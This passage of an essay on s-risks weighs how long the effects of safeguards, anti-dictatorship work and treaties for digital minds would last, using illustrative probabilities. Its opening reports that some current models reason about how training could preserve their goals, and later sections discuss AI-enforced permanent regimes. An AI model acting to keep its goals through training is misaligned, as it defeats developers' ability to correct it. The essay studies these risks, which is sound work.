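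Evidence from current models is relevant only to an early step in this argument. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how training on its outputs could reinforce some behaviours. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but similar reasoning could preserve goals they don't want. OpenAI has also observed an internal model considering, during training, how its actions might shape later models. Such reasoning doesn't show that either model succeeded in preserving a disposition, and it is very weak evidence about whether a disposition would persist through many generations of separately trained systems.

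### Multiplying the conditions

The chance that a safeguard makes a lasting difference falls quickly when several conditions must all hold. Suppose developers have just given a system a trait that makes it less likely to cause an s-risk. The trait has an 80% chance of surviving that system's further training, and each new generation of systems has an 80% chance of inheriting it from the one before. There is a 50% chance that competitors without the trait don't prevail, and a 30% chance that nobody else would have supplied it in time. These numbers are invented, and the example treats the conditions as independent.

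| Generations before the decisive system | Chance that the trait is inherited throughout | Chance that all conditions hold | Least likely condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12% | Nobody else would have supplied it |
| 3 | 51% | 6% | Nobody else would have supplied it |
| 10 | 11% | 1.3% | Inheritance |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.14% | Inheritance |

Inheritance is the condition least likely to be met from the sixth generation onwards, because it is the only one that must be met again in every generation. With ten generations to go, raising the chance of inheritance from 80% to 95% per generation would raise the overall probability from 1.3% to about 7%. Preventing every competitor from prevailing would only double the original 1.3%. If the decisive system is close, the main concern is instead whether the work is redundant.

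Suppose there is a 1% chance that the decisive system will create a permanent suffering state, and that the trait would halve that chance. On these figures, giving today's system the trait with three generations to go removes about 0.03 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.5 points if the effect were guaranteed. A research project that makes developers ten percentage points more likely to adopt the trait removes a tenth as much, or about 3 in 100,000. That could still matter a great deal if the suffering would be astronomical.

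The real figure may be lower because the conditions aren't independent. If customers like a trait, developers will tend to keep it, but they would probably have added it anyway. For example, half of all proposed traits might be popular, with a 95% chance of inheritance per generation and a 10% chance that nobody else would have supplied them. For the unpopular half, these chances might be 50% and 90%. Multiplying the average chance that a trait lasts three generations by the average chance that nobody else would have supplied it gives about 25%. Calculating the result for each group and then averaging gives about 10%.

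Popular and unpopular traits have about the same chance of making a difference over three generations, at 9% and 11%. Over ten generations, the chance is still 6% for popular traits but less than 0.1% for unpopular ones. Someone who expects the decisive system soon can therefore reasonably work on safeguards that nobody else wants. Someone who expects a longer wait should look for safeguards that later developers would have their own reasons to keep but might not think of in time. Surrogate goals could be an example if they really have no drawbacks.

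Much of the work on preventing extinction from AI also has a lasting effect only if later systems keep the safeguards and nobody else would have supplied them. A company that makes this year's model safe hasn't prevented next year's model, or a competitor's, from killing everyone. Developers have stronger reasons to keep safeguards against their own deaths than safeguards against the suffering of digital minds, so later systems are probably more likely to keep the safeguards against extinction. For the same reason, someone else is also more likely to have supplied those safeguards anyway. Deflecting an asteroid is different because nobody has to repeat the work for that asteroid.

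## Preventing a permanent cruel dictatorship: where the two arguments match

Stopping a cruel person from taking permanent control of the world has more in common with deflecting an asteroid than with adding a safeguard to an AI model. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) propose work to prevent such a takeover. They worry about people who score very high on some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler ordered a film of the slow hanging of the men who had tried to kill him in 1944 and, according to Albert Speer, watched it repeatedly.

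Althaus and Baumann fear that future technology could remove every check on a cruel dictator. They imagine a Hitler or Stalin with advanced AI that obeys him and the ability to copy his mind onto a computer, so he would never have to die. If he gained control of the Earth, that would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose its chance of a better future. It would also be an s-risk, because nobody could restrain his cruelty.

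One of their main proposals is to develop tests for malevolence that people can't cheat. Anyone can lie in a questionnaire. The most dangerous people also have enough self-control to stay out of prison, so psychologists learn little about them from studying convicts. Former colleagues' reports would be harder to fake, and brain scans might be harder still. Governments could then screen candidates for powerful posts, much as they do for security clearances, and AI developers could screen the people whose feedback shapes advanced systems. Althaus and Baumann also favour stable democracies with a separation of powers, though they note that many people already work on these.

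Even an imperfect test could help. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will exclude about 50 innocent people. But only about 0.1% of those who pass will be malevolent, compared with 1% of all the candidates. If the cleverest malevolent candidates can fool the test, so that it catches only two of the ten, the share will still be above 0.8%. A government might also abuse such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

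It is hard to tell how much leaders' personalities matter. Althaus and Baumann admit that political instability and extreme ideologies may explain more of the worst atrocities than personality does, and that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists the problem as "sometimes recommended" and says it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than for its top priorities.

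### How a regime could become permanent

The idea that a society could remain stable for billions of years once had little detailed support. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, called it one of the weakest points in his argument about the importance of this century. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defends the idea much more thoroughly. It covers whether very stable institutions would be feasible once AGI exists, but has little on whether anyone would build them.

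A regime that wanted to last would first have to preserve its aims. Written laws leave gaps, and later judges fill them in their own way. An AI system trained to understand a ruler's wishes could judge new cases directly, and the regime could keep identical copies of it in so many places that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that most copies will be corrupted is 0.03% with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine.

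The regime would also have to keep its AI systems loyal, since their goals might change as they learned about the world. It could regularly start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know about a difficult case, and compare its verdict with those of the working systems. It could also brief several fresh copies differently and have them vote. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. An especially cautious regime could ban any philosophy or science that might unsettle its systems.

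All this assumes that developers can reliably give an AI system the goals they choose, which they can't yet do. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem would be easier for a dominant regime than it is for today's developers. The regime could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid everyone else from building less controllable systems.

Finally, the regime would have to defeat its enemies. If loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and engineers, no mutiny or strike could bring it down. It would still have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival state. Finnveden and colleagues see alien civilisations as the main remaining threat, but think humanity's descendants probably won't meet any for billions of years. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion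 years.

Human rulers and subjects could change too. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Later rulers might also design their subjects, whether digital or biological, to approve of the regime, and would then have little need for secret police.

Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. As described earlier, they could use each period of secure power to obtain a longer one, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues point out that a gradual approach spreads the cost and lets rulers put off deciding what they want to preserve. It also means that the point of no return could come well before anyone can rule forever. People who want to prevent a permanent dictatorship may therefore have to act while the ruler's power still looks temporary.

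### The match with extinction

In the duration formula, the recovery rate is zero for a permanent regime and close to zero for extinction.

| | Extinction averted | Permanent cruel regime averted |
|---|---|---|
| Why the disaster would have lasted | Nobody would be left to reverse it | The rulers could stop anyone from reversing it |
| What must last after a success | Human survival | The absence of such a regime |
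| What would end the benefit | A later extinction | A later regime of the same kind |

If a few army officers prevent a coup that would have led to a permanent cruel regime, later changes in their country don't undo what they achieved. This is true even if, fifty years later, the country has abandoned the constitution they were defending and hardly anyone shares their politics or remembers their names. In the same way, a change of religion doesn't undo the deflection of an asteroid.

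The regime doesn't have to be permanent for this to work. The next table shows how many years, on average, stopping it makes a difference. The left-hand column is how long the regime would have lasted on average, and the other two give the results for different average waits before another such regime arises.

| Regime would have lasted | Next one after 10,000 years | Next one after 1 million years |
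|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99 | 100 |
| 10,000 years | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| 1 million years | 9,900 | 500,000 |
| Forever | 10,000 | 1 million |

If another such regime is likely to arise within about 10,000 years, it makes almost no difference whether the first would have lasted a million years or forever, because either way it would have outlasted the period of freedom that its defeat made possible.

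That period could be short. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a civilisation has a fixed chance of entering some stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. So the officers, like people who deflect an asteroid, have only delayed the disaster unless civilisation reaches a safe condition before another one happens.

One significant difference is that a defeated dictator may leave an opening for a rival, whereas a deflected asteroid isn't replaced by another. If there is a 30% chance that someone equally cruel will quickly seize the same power, stopping the first dictator achieves only 70% of what it seems to. This is a reason to prevent anyone from gaining absolute power, as well as to keep sadists away from it. If a mild dictator takes over permanently instead, the world may avoid the worst suffering, but it still loses the chance to choose a different future.

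A preventive measure may also have to last until it is needed. If officials adopt a screening test today and the decisive struggle for power comes in 40 years, their successors must still be using it then. An asteroid catalogue must likewise stay in use until someone spots a dangerous object. But if a coup fails at the decisive moment, that failure can prevent a dictatorship without any such continuity.

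### Objections to permanence

The match with extinction depends on whether a cruel regime could last, and history gives some reason to doubt it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and empires, religions and ideologies have all changed greatly. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot. He thinks the main causes of past upheaval, such as the deaths of rulers, new inventions and foreign rivals, could all end.

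The evidence on these causes is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. Most dictators therefore seem to lose power for reasons other than old age. But the most totalitarian regimes have been harder to remove from within. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, while foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A world government with an immortal ruler would face neither the ruler's death nor a foreign invasion. Still, these are only a few cases, and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed, partly because of political pressure at home.

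Another objection is that a dictator with centuries to think might lose interest in cruelty or decide to give up power. MacAskill accepts that this is possible but thinks a dictator is less likely than other people to reflect seriously, because nobody can force him to listen to criticism. The dictator might even alter his own mind so that he could never doubt his beliefs. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds that sadists may enjoy inflicting suffering for its own sake and fanatics may believe that their enemies morally deserve it, so neither would necessarily see anything to correct.

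This objection is much more damaging if every cruel dictator would eventually relent than if some never would. If half would relent within a century and the other half never would, the expected benefit of stopping one would fall by about half. But if every dictator had a 1% chance of relenting each year, however long he had ruled, the average regime would last only a century, and the match with extinction would disappear. MacAskill's mechanisms are meant to rule out this second pattern by letting rulers protect their aims from their own future doubts.

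Competition might also weaken a cruel regime. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering even though early farmers were less healthy. Farming societies could feed more people, so they tended to win fights over land, and nobody had to choose the result. A regime that spends its resources on cruelty might similarly lose to rivals that don't. Assadi finds it hard to see how people could escape such pressures without a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

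MacAskill argues that one or more of these conditions could well hold. He expects rapid progress in AI to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. If that doesn't happen, rival powers could have AI systems enforce treaties between them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power keeps what it has. Forecasters on Metaculus are less convinced that a single power will dominate, and give a 74% chance that several powers will share control of transformative AI. Even then, an advantage for defenders could let a cruel regime survive within its own borders. Competition wouldn't necessarily prevent an s-risk either. Assadi warns that it could settle into a stable pattern that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a pattern might involve enormous suffering even without a dictator.

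Space settlement raises a similar problem, because a ruler on Earth could not closely supervise colonies thousands of light years away, and their goals might diverge over time. Finnveden and colleagues reply that close supervision would be unnecessary if every expedition carried the same stored goals and the same methods for checking them. This reply is more convincing for colonies run by copied software than for those of free human settlers. MacAskill adds that if star systems are easy to defend, the groups that settle them first could keep them indefinitely. So even if most colonies became humane, they might be unable to free the people in those that stayed cruel.

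These objections leave it uncertain whether a regime could be permanent, but the case for preventing one doesn't require certainty. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of being permanent and would last a century on average if it weren't. Suppose also that if it were stopped, another would arise after 10,000 years. Stopping it then makes a difference for about 2,080 years on average, and 96% of that comes from the chance of permanence. If that chance is only 1%, the average falls to about 200 years.

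Every reason to think bad regimes could be permanent also strengthens this argument for s-risk work. People who are sure that nothing but extinction lasts can consistently dismiss the argument, because on their view a cruel regime would eventually fall like any other. But anyone who accepts that the regime would be permanent must also accept that the benefits of preventing it would last.

### When a permanent regime would be an s-risk

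A dictatorship could last forever without causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Its rulers might care only about wealth, safety and praise, and subjects designed to approve of them might be content. Such a regime could still be a tragedy, because it would prevent a much better future.

Scale matters as well as duration. If a regime stayed on Earth, ruled ten billion people a century for a million years and tortured 1% of them, it would torture a trillion people. If it ruled the 10²⁴ lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate and tortured the same share, it would have ten billion times as many victims. A cruel regime therefore becomes an s-risk mainly if it settles space or creates vast numbers of digital minds. It might not need to rule everyone, since ruling 1% of the reachable universe could be enough.

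MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators have dark traits more often than average, which makes them more likely to do something like torture their enemies for entertainment. DiGiovanni suggests that dictators might also impose extreme punishments to display their power, and that the desire to see wrongdoers suffer is common enough to survive into the far future.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of how many people hold an extreme form of this desire. Participants counted if they met three conditions: they agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever; they chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain; and they said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three, as did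 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These figures are disturbing but probably a poor guide to what people would do. The questions were abstract, the online samples did not represent whole countries, and many participants contradicted themselves. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion. Agreeing with a statement in a survey is also much easier than building and running a system of torture. The results mainly show that we can't assume a powerful ruler would find the idea unthinkable.

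An s-risk may be more likely to come from indifference than from cruelty. A dictator with no wish to hurt anyone might still run an economy on digital workers who suffer. DiGiovanni says it is unclear how hard it would be to design such workers to feel little or no pain. If it is easy, even a callous regime would probably do little harm this way, but if it is hard, any permanent regime that didn't care about digital minds could be an s-risk.

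To see what screening leaders might achieve, imagine 100 possible permanent dictatorships. Thirty have a malevolent or fanatical ruler, and each of these has a 30% chance of causing astronomical suffering. Each of the other 70 has a 5% chance, mostly through indifference. These figures are guesses. On average, 12.5 of the 100 regimes would cause astronomical suffering. Replacing every malevolent or fanatical ruler with an ordinary dictator would reduce that number to five, and preventing all 100 dictatorships would reduce it to zero.

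On these guesses, seven out of eight permanent dictatorships would be bad without being s-risks. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. So even if preventing a permanent cruel regime makes a difference for as long as preventing extinction does, the probability of such a regime may be lower, which leaves less to remove. But DiGiovanni suggests that s-risks from malevolent people may be easier to prevent than those from AI systems, because people's behaviour is easier to predict.

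## Permanent legal protection for digital minds: the price of making safeguards last

Once people have prevented a permanent cruel regime, later generations can organise society in almost any other way without undoing that success. A law protecting digital minds leaves those generations less freedom, because in this case the s-risk argument depends on a particular good arrangement lasting. Suppose countries sign a founding treaty that forbids anyone to make a sentient AI system suffer severely. If companies or governments would otherwise run miserable digital workers whenever it was profitable, the treaty has to stay in force and remain effective for as long as such workers could exist.

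Goodwill probably couldn't replace the treaty. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* points out that most customers would ignore how a service affects the digital minds that provide it, so prices wouldn't reflect harm to those minds. Competition would then erode voluntary protections unless a government penalised companies that dropped them.

### What has to stay fixed

A treaty's drafters must settle who counts as a digital mind, what nobody may do to one, and who enforces the rule. Each of these can weaken while the text stays the same.

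Regulators can't observe suffering directly, so they would decide which systems to protect by looking for indicators, such as certain kinds of internal processing. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* warns that developers would then have an incentive to hide the indicators, or to remove them while keeping the features that matter morally. AI systems that aren't sentient might also imitate the indicators to gain protection. If the treaty came to cover vast numbers of these systems, the expense could make it collapse, or provoke a backlash that stripped protection from minds that needed it.

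Reinterpretation can narrow what a treaty forbids. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating territory in space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, this was usually read until recently as ruling out private claims too, but space companies and their allies are now trying to change that. The dispute is over whether the ban applies only to states, and whether someone may own a resource after removing it from where it was found. Common Wealth opposes the change, so it may overstate how settled the older reading was. A ban on cruel treatment of digital minds could be narrowed in a similar way if courts decided that training a system didn't count as "treatment".

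Enforcement of an international agreement can fail because a country withdraws, developers move to a country that never joined, or the number of digital minds outgrows the inspectors' capacity. Copying digital minds may take far fewer resources than protecting them. Inspectors who can check a million minds a year could cover a whole population of a million, but only 0.1% of a population of a billion.

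If reinterpretation, withdrawal and activity beyond the enforcers' reach each have a one in 300 chance per year of ending the protection, it will last 100 years on average. AI judges that reliably applied the drafters' intentions might eliminate the danger of reinterpretation, but that would raise the average only to 150 years. To do much better, the treaty would have to stop countries from leaving. The AI-enforced treaties that Forethought describes might achieve this, but each side would need to verify the other's military and police AI. That would require a far better understanding of how these systems work internally than anyone has now.

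### What rigidity costs

A treaty that nobody can leave would probably contain mistakes, and binding later people to them would destroy some of the option value that survival preserves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that current human norms won't always suit digital minds. For example, a ban on switching a mind off might be vital if the mind would be lost forever, but pointless if its owner could restart it unharmed.

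Several American states have already acted early in the opposite direction, denying AI legal personhood with no expiry date. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned it. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator proposed a similar law in September 2026. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost objects that none of the laws and bills he examined includes an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

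A state that bans legal personhood for digital minds could still outlaw cruelty to them, since anti-cruelty laws protect animals that aren't legal persons. A Missouri bill that declares AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law would be much harder to reconcile with an anti-cruelty law. But a later legislature could repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, while repealing a treaty enforced by AI that way might be impossible.

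MacAskill and Assadi give an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* of a permanent institution that reduces risk but costs too much. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century will fall from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If extinction is worth 0 and a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, the expected values are

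without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The government adds 0.01 by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse. It would be worth forming only if it eliminated an extinction risk of more than 5%.

The example depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose the government could be relied on to dissolve once people had good defences against biological weapons, and lowered the value of only the first tenth of the future. The expected value would then be 0.995, higher than 0.99. The two options would break even if the loss affected a fifth of the future's value. So the world government might be worth creating if its founders could guarantee that it would end.

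A similar calculation works for the treaty on digital minds, except that the outcome it prevents is worse than extinction. Let M be how bad a future with an s-risk would be, relative to how good a future without one would be. If M is 9, for instance, the bad future is nine times as bad as the good one is good. Let c be the share of the good future's value that the treaty's rigidity costs, and let q be the probability of an s-risk that remains with the treaty in force. The treaty is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of an s-risk by more than

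c(1 − q) / (1 + M)

The denominator is 1 + M because any probability the treaty shifts from the bad future goes to the good one, so the gain includes both the harm avoided and the good future that replaces it. When q is small, the threshold is close to c/(1 + M), which the table gives in percentage points.

| How bad the averted future is (M) | Rigidity costs 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
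| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The top right figure is the world government's break-even point. A treaty that also sacrifices 5% of the future's value, but targets an s-risk with an M of 9, needs to remove only a tenth as much risk to break even. Someone who gives suffering extra weight would use a higher M and accept a rigid treaty for an even smaller reduction in risk. But a treaty can't remove more risk than there is. If the total probability of the s-risk were 0.1%, a treaty that sacrificed 5% of the future's value would lose more value than it protected at an M of 9, even if it worked perfectly.

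The treaty might also cause suffering if it contains a mistake. Suppose the s-risk has a probability of 1% without the treaty and 0.2% with a treaty that correctly defines who counts. If the definition leaves out a kind of mind that later becomes common, and nobody can amend it, the probability is 3%. The treaty then raises the overall risk if the chance of this error exceeds about 29%. The chance must be below about 11% for the treaty to achieve the half-percentage-point reduction needed to justify a 5% loss. Even people who care only about preventing suffering therefore have a reason to want a treaty that later generations can correct.

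### Rules that expire or forbid less

One way to limit the damage from mistakes is to make major laws expire unless legislators renew them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests a term of 20 years, for example, or one that ends after computers have done a set amount of computation, which would make sense if AI greatly accelerated social change. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because they knew the first terms were temporary.

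Renewal clauses make it easier to correct mistakes, but also to lose good protections. If legislators have a 95% chance of renewing the treaty every 20 years, it will last 400 years on average and has only about an 8% chance of surviving fifty votes over a thousand years. For a 90% chance of surviving all fifty, each renewal would need to be about 99.8% likely. If the danger would be over within 40 years or so, the treaty would need only one or two renewals, and the clause would do little harm. If every generation will be tempted to exploit digital minds, the clause is a serious weakness.

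Legislators could instead review the treaty regularly but leave it in force unless they vote to change it. Rost suggests a version of this for the state laws on personhood, with a review required if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. He also praises Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as evidence develops. Under this kind of review, inattention or deadlock wouldn't end the protection, though a determined majority still could.

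Digital minds could defend the treaty if they had political power. A commenter on *Three kinds of digital minds governance* argues that beings with a say in government are more likely to keep their rights when others no longer want to grant them. But a mind that can copy itself could multiply its votes, so giving digital minds the vote might let whoever made the most copies control the rest of government policy too.

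The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Basic Rights for AIs* proposes a much narrower rule modeled on Article 5 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which forbids torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The rule would not settle questions about property, contracts or votes. If the ban reduced the future's value by 0.1% and a detailed constitution for digital minds reduced it by 5%, the ban would need to remove only a fiftieth as much risk to be worth having. It might also last longer, because fewer people would have a reason to repeal it. But courts might not apply a ban on extreme harm to an economy in which trillions of workers were each mildly miserable, and some s-risks could take that form.

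Another possibility is to delay creating digital minds until people know how to treat them. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that governments could do a lot without a universal ban. They could tax AI systems that have more of the features associated with sentience, require a licence to release them, or ban only certain kinds for a limited time. Developers who could get the same performance from a system without those features would then probably choose that system. Unlike a permanent code of rights, a delay doesn't require anyone to know yet what digital minds are owed. When the delay ends, though, people will still have to put some protection in place.

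### The first division of the stars

Settling space could make legal protection for digital minds, or the lack of it, permanent even if no one writes a permanent law. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If these systems are easy to defend, the first settlers might keep them indefinitely, whether they protect digital minds or torture them. A group with 1% of the systems would have 10²⁰.

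MacAskill and Assadi give several reasons to think defenders would have the advantage. Attackers would struggle to hit specific targets light years away. Defenders could shield themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers hoped to capture.

Wiblin gives a more detailed argument about wars between galaxies, summarising an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge for 80,000 Hours. He considers an attack on a galaxy 2.5 million light years away. A laser would give no warning, but by the time its beam arrived, anything that moved unpredictably would be somewhere else. A missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards its target, but the defenders might have about a quarter of a million years to see it coming, and a small push would make it miss. Invasion ships would have to carry fuel to slow down, and their exhaust would reveal them for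 thousands of years.

Single star systems may still be hard to defend, because the same missile fired from a star four light years away would arrive only about five months after the light from its launch. Wiblin also says that the defenders' advantage depends on advanced technology and on spreading out. A civilisation clustered around a few planets would be an easy target, so early settlements might change hands many times before any division became permanent.

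If the defenders' advantage holds, the failure and recovery rates would both be close to zero once settlers had divided up the stars. A protective rule that covered most settlers by then could matter for as long as averting extinction does. Since the rule would be hard to enforce by invasion later, protection would have to be a condition of settling, and the AI systems accompanying each expedition would have to enforce it.

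*How to Make the Future Better* predicts that, by default, whoever seizes resources in space will keep them. It suggests delaying such claims, either with a ban or with an agreement that takes effect only when, for instance, the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New treaties could also require international consent for travel beyond the solar system. MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass now with little opposition, because few governments expect it to matter soon.

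Delaying space settlement by a century would use up only one ten-millionth of a future lasting a billion years. But a single breach might be permanent. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would power small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy still within reach, so one defector with enough energy could claim a great deal of territory. If the chance of a breach is 0.5% each year, a ban on settlement has about a 90% chance of holding for 20 years but only a 61% chance of holding for a century. Negotiators who want to use the delay to secure protections for digital minds would therefore do better to agree early on a narrow ban on extreme cruelty and leave the harder questions about rights and ownership for later.

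## What the difference does to the expected value of early work

A rule that the first settlers carry to other stars could matter for as long as preventing extinction does, while a law that the next parliament repeals may have no lasting effect. The table compares how long the effects of the six proposals could last.

| Proposal | What must last | For how long | What would undo it | Would the alternative have been permanent? |
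|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | Human survival | Most of the long future that gives the work its value | Extinction from another cause | Yes, unless another civilisation replaced humanity |
| Leaving the choice to later generations | Survival, with people able and willing to choose well | Until the irreversible choices | Extinction, or rulers who refuse to correct a terrible future | Yes |
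| Spreading moral concern | Concern for all sentient beings | Until a decision settles how people treat them | Backlash, competition or gradual loss | Usually not, since others might have spread it later |
| Designing AI systems that avoid causing suffering | A trait, through many generations of systems | Until a system can fix its own goals | Retraining, or a successor or rival without the trait | Only if the decisive system would have caused permanent suffering |
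| Preventing a cruel dictatorship | The absence of such a regime | As long as the regime would have ruled | Another regime of the same kind | Yes, if the regime could really have lasted |
| Legal protection for digital minds | The treaty, its meaning and its enforcement | As long as anyone could gain by abusing digital minds | Repeal, reinterpretation or withdrawal | Not usually, but settlers might have made the abuse permanent |

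People who set up something good need it to last, and it must be something that wouldn't have happened anyway, while people who avert a permanent disaster only need that disaster not to happen later. Moral campaigns, AI safeguards and treaties therefore usually need more persistence than asteroid detection does, though preventing a cruel regime that would never have ended needs only about as much persistence as asteroid detection.

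Making a good arrangement permanent doesn't guarantee a lasting difference. In a reply to Hutchinson, Vasco Grilo considers the European Union's ban on battery cages for chickens. He thinks that even if the ban lasts forever, spending $10,000 less on the campaign for it would not have changed the expected number of caged chickens a million years from now. In his view, the ban speeds up the move away from cages by perhaps three to ten years, and the campaigners can take credit for only some of that. Asteroid detection avoids this problem because human extinction would have been permanent.

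### When nobody knows how long a norm will last

In the earlier illustration, averting extinction made a difference for 10,000 years and adopting a protective norm made a difference for 120, which is 83 times shorter. That comparison assumed that the campaigners know how quickly the norm's effect will fade. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the effect lasts 120 years and a 10% chance that it lasts 10,000. The expected duration is

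0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,108 years

so averting extinction now matters for only about nine times as long. Call this ratio the persistence penalty.

| Chance that the norm's effect lasts 10,000 years | Expected duration | Persistence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 years | 83 |
| 0.1% | 130 years | 77 |
| 1% | 219 years | 46 |
| 10% | 1,108 years | 9 |
| 50% | 5,060 years | 2 |

More generally, if the norm has a probability *p* of mattering for as long as averting extinction does, its expected duration is at least *p* times as long, so the penalty can't exceed 1/*p*. This limit matters most when the future is very long. If averting extinction mattered for a million years, the penalty for a norm that was sure to fade after 120 years would be more than 8,000, but it would be just under ten if the norm had a 10% chance of lasting the full million years.

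The norm's effect can outlast the norm itself if it influences a lock-in before disappearing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lock-in settles the treatment of digital minds while the norm is in force, and a 20% chance that the norm changes the result. Then *p* is 10%. If the chance of such a lock-in is instead 5%, *p* falls to 1% and the penalty rises from nine to 46.

The length of the future is also uncertain, so the penalty depends on whether the norm lasts in the long futures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation becomes secure enough to survive for ten million years, and that otherwise averting extinction adds 10,000 years. On average, averting extinction then adds about a million years. Suppose also that the norm has a 5% overall chance of a lasting effect. If it lasts only in the secure futures, its expected duration is about 500,000 years and the penalty is only a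 factor of two. If it lasts only in the insecure futures, its expected duration is about 600 years and the penalty is a factor of more than 1,600.

So the relevant probability is the chance that a norm lasts given that humanity survives. This may well be higher than the overall chance that the norm lasts, since whatever makes humanity secure might also preserve institutions.

### Relying on improbable outcomes

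About 90% of the norm's expected duration comes from an outcome with only a 10% chance. Relying on a 10% chance seems tolerable, since people insure their houses against much less likely events, but the same arithmetic applies to far smaller probabilities. If the norm had a one-in-a-million chance of mattering for ten billion years, its expected duration would be more than 10,000 years, and nearly 99% of that would come from that unlikely case. A small error in a guess about that case would outweigh everything the campaigners knew about the next few centuries.

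The same objection applies to extinction prevention. Tarsney's million-dollar grant raised the chance of survival by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and its value depended heavily on the chance of a very long future. Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities should discount both kinds of work, but should often discount work on norms more, because its success also depends on the norm lasting.

Expected-value reasoning can look wrong even at ordinary probabilities. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill imagined a large, free and very happy society that stays within the solar system for about five billion years. He compared it with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society twenty times as large. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value of the certain society, but he finds taking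 it problematic.

Intuitions about terrible futures may differ from those about good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the solar system's resources support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker could use a technology that might painlessly end civilisation before this hell begins, but might instead make it ten times as large. MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that the larger hell would be ten times as bad, in which case the technology is worth using only if the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten. If they are right, doubts about multiplying probabilities by enormous stakes count more against trying to create huge good futures than against trying to prevent huge bad ones.

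### What can outweigh the penalty

An effort's value also depends on how likely the danger is, how much of it the effort removes and how bad the outcome would be. In the next table, extinction prevention scores 1 on every factor. The other numbers are invented, except for the norm's duration, which comes from the calculation above.

| Factor, relative to extinction prevention | Campaign for a protective norm | Prevention of a permanent cruel regime |
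|---|---|---|
| Probability of the danger | 0.1 | 0.05 |
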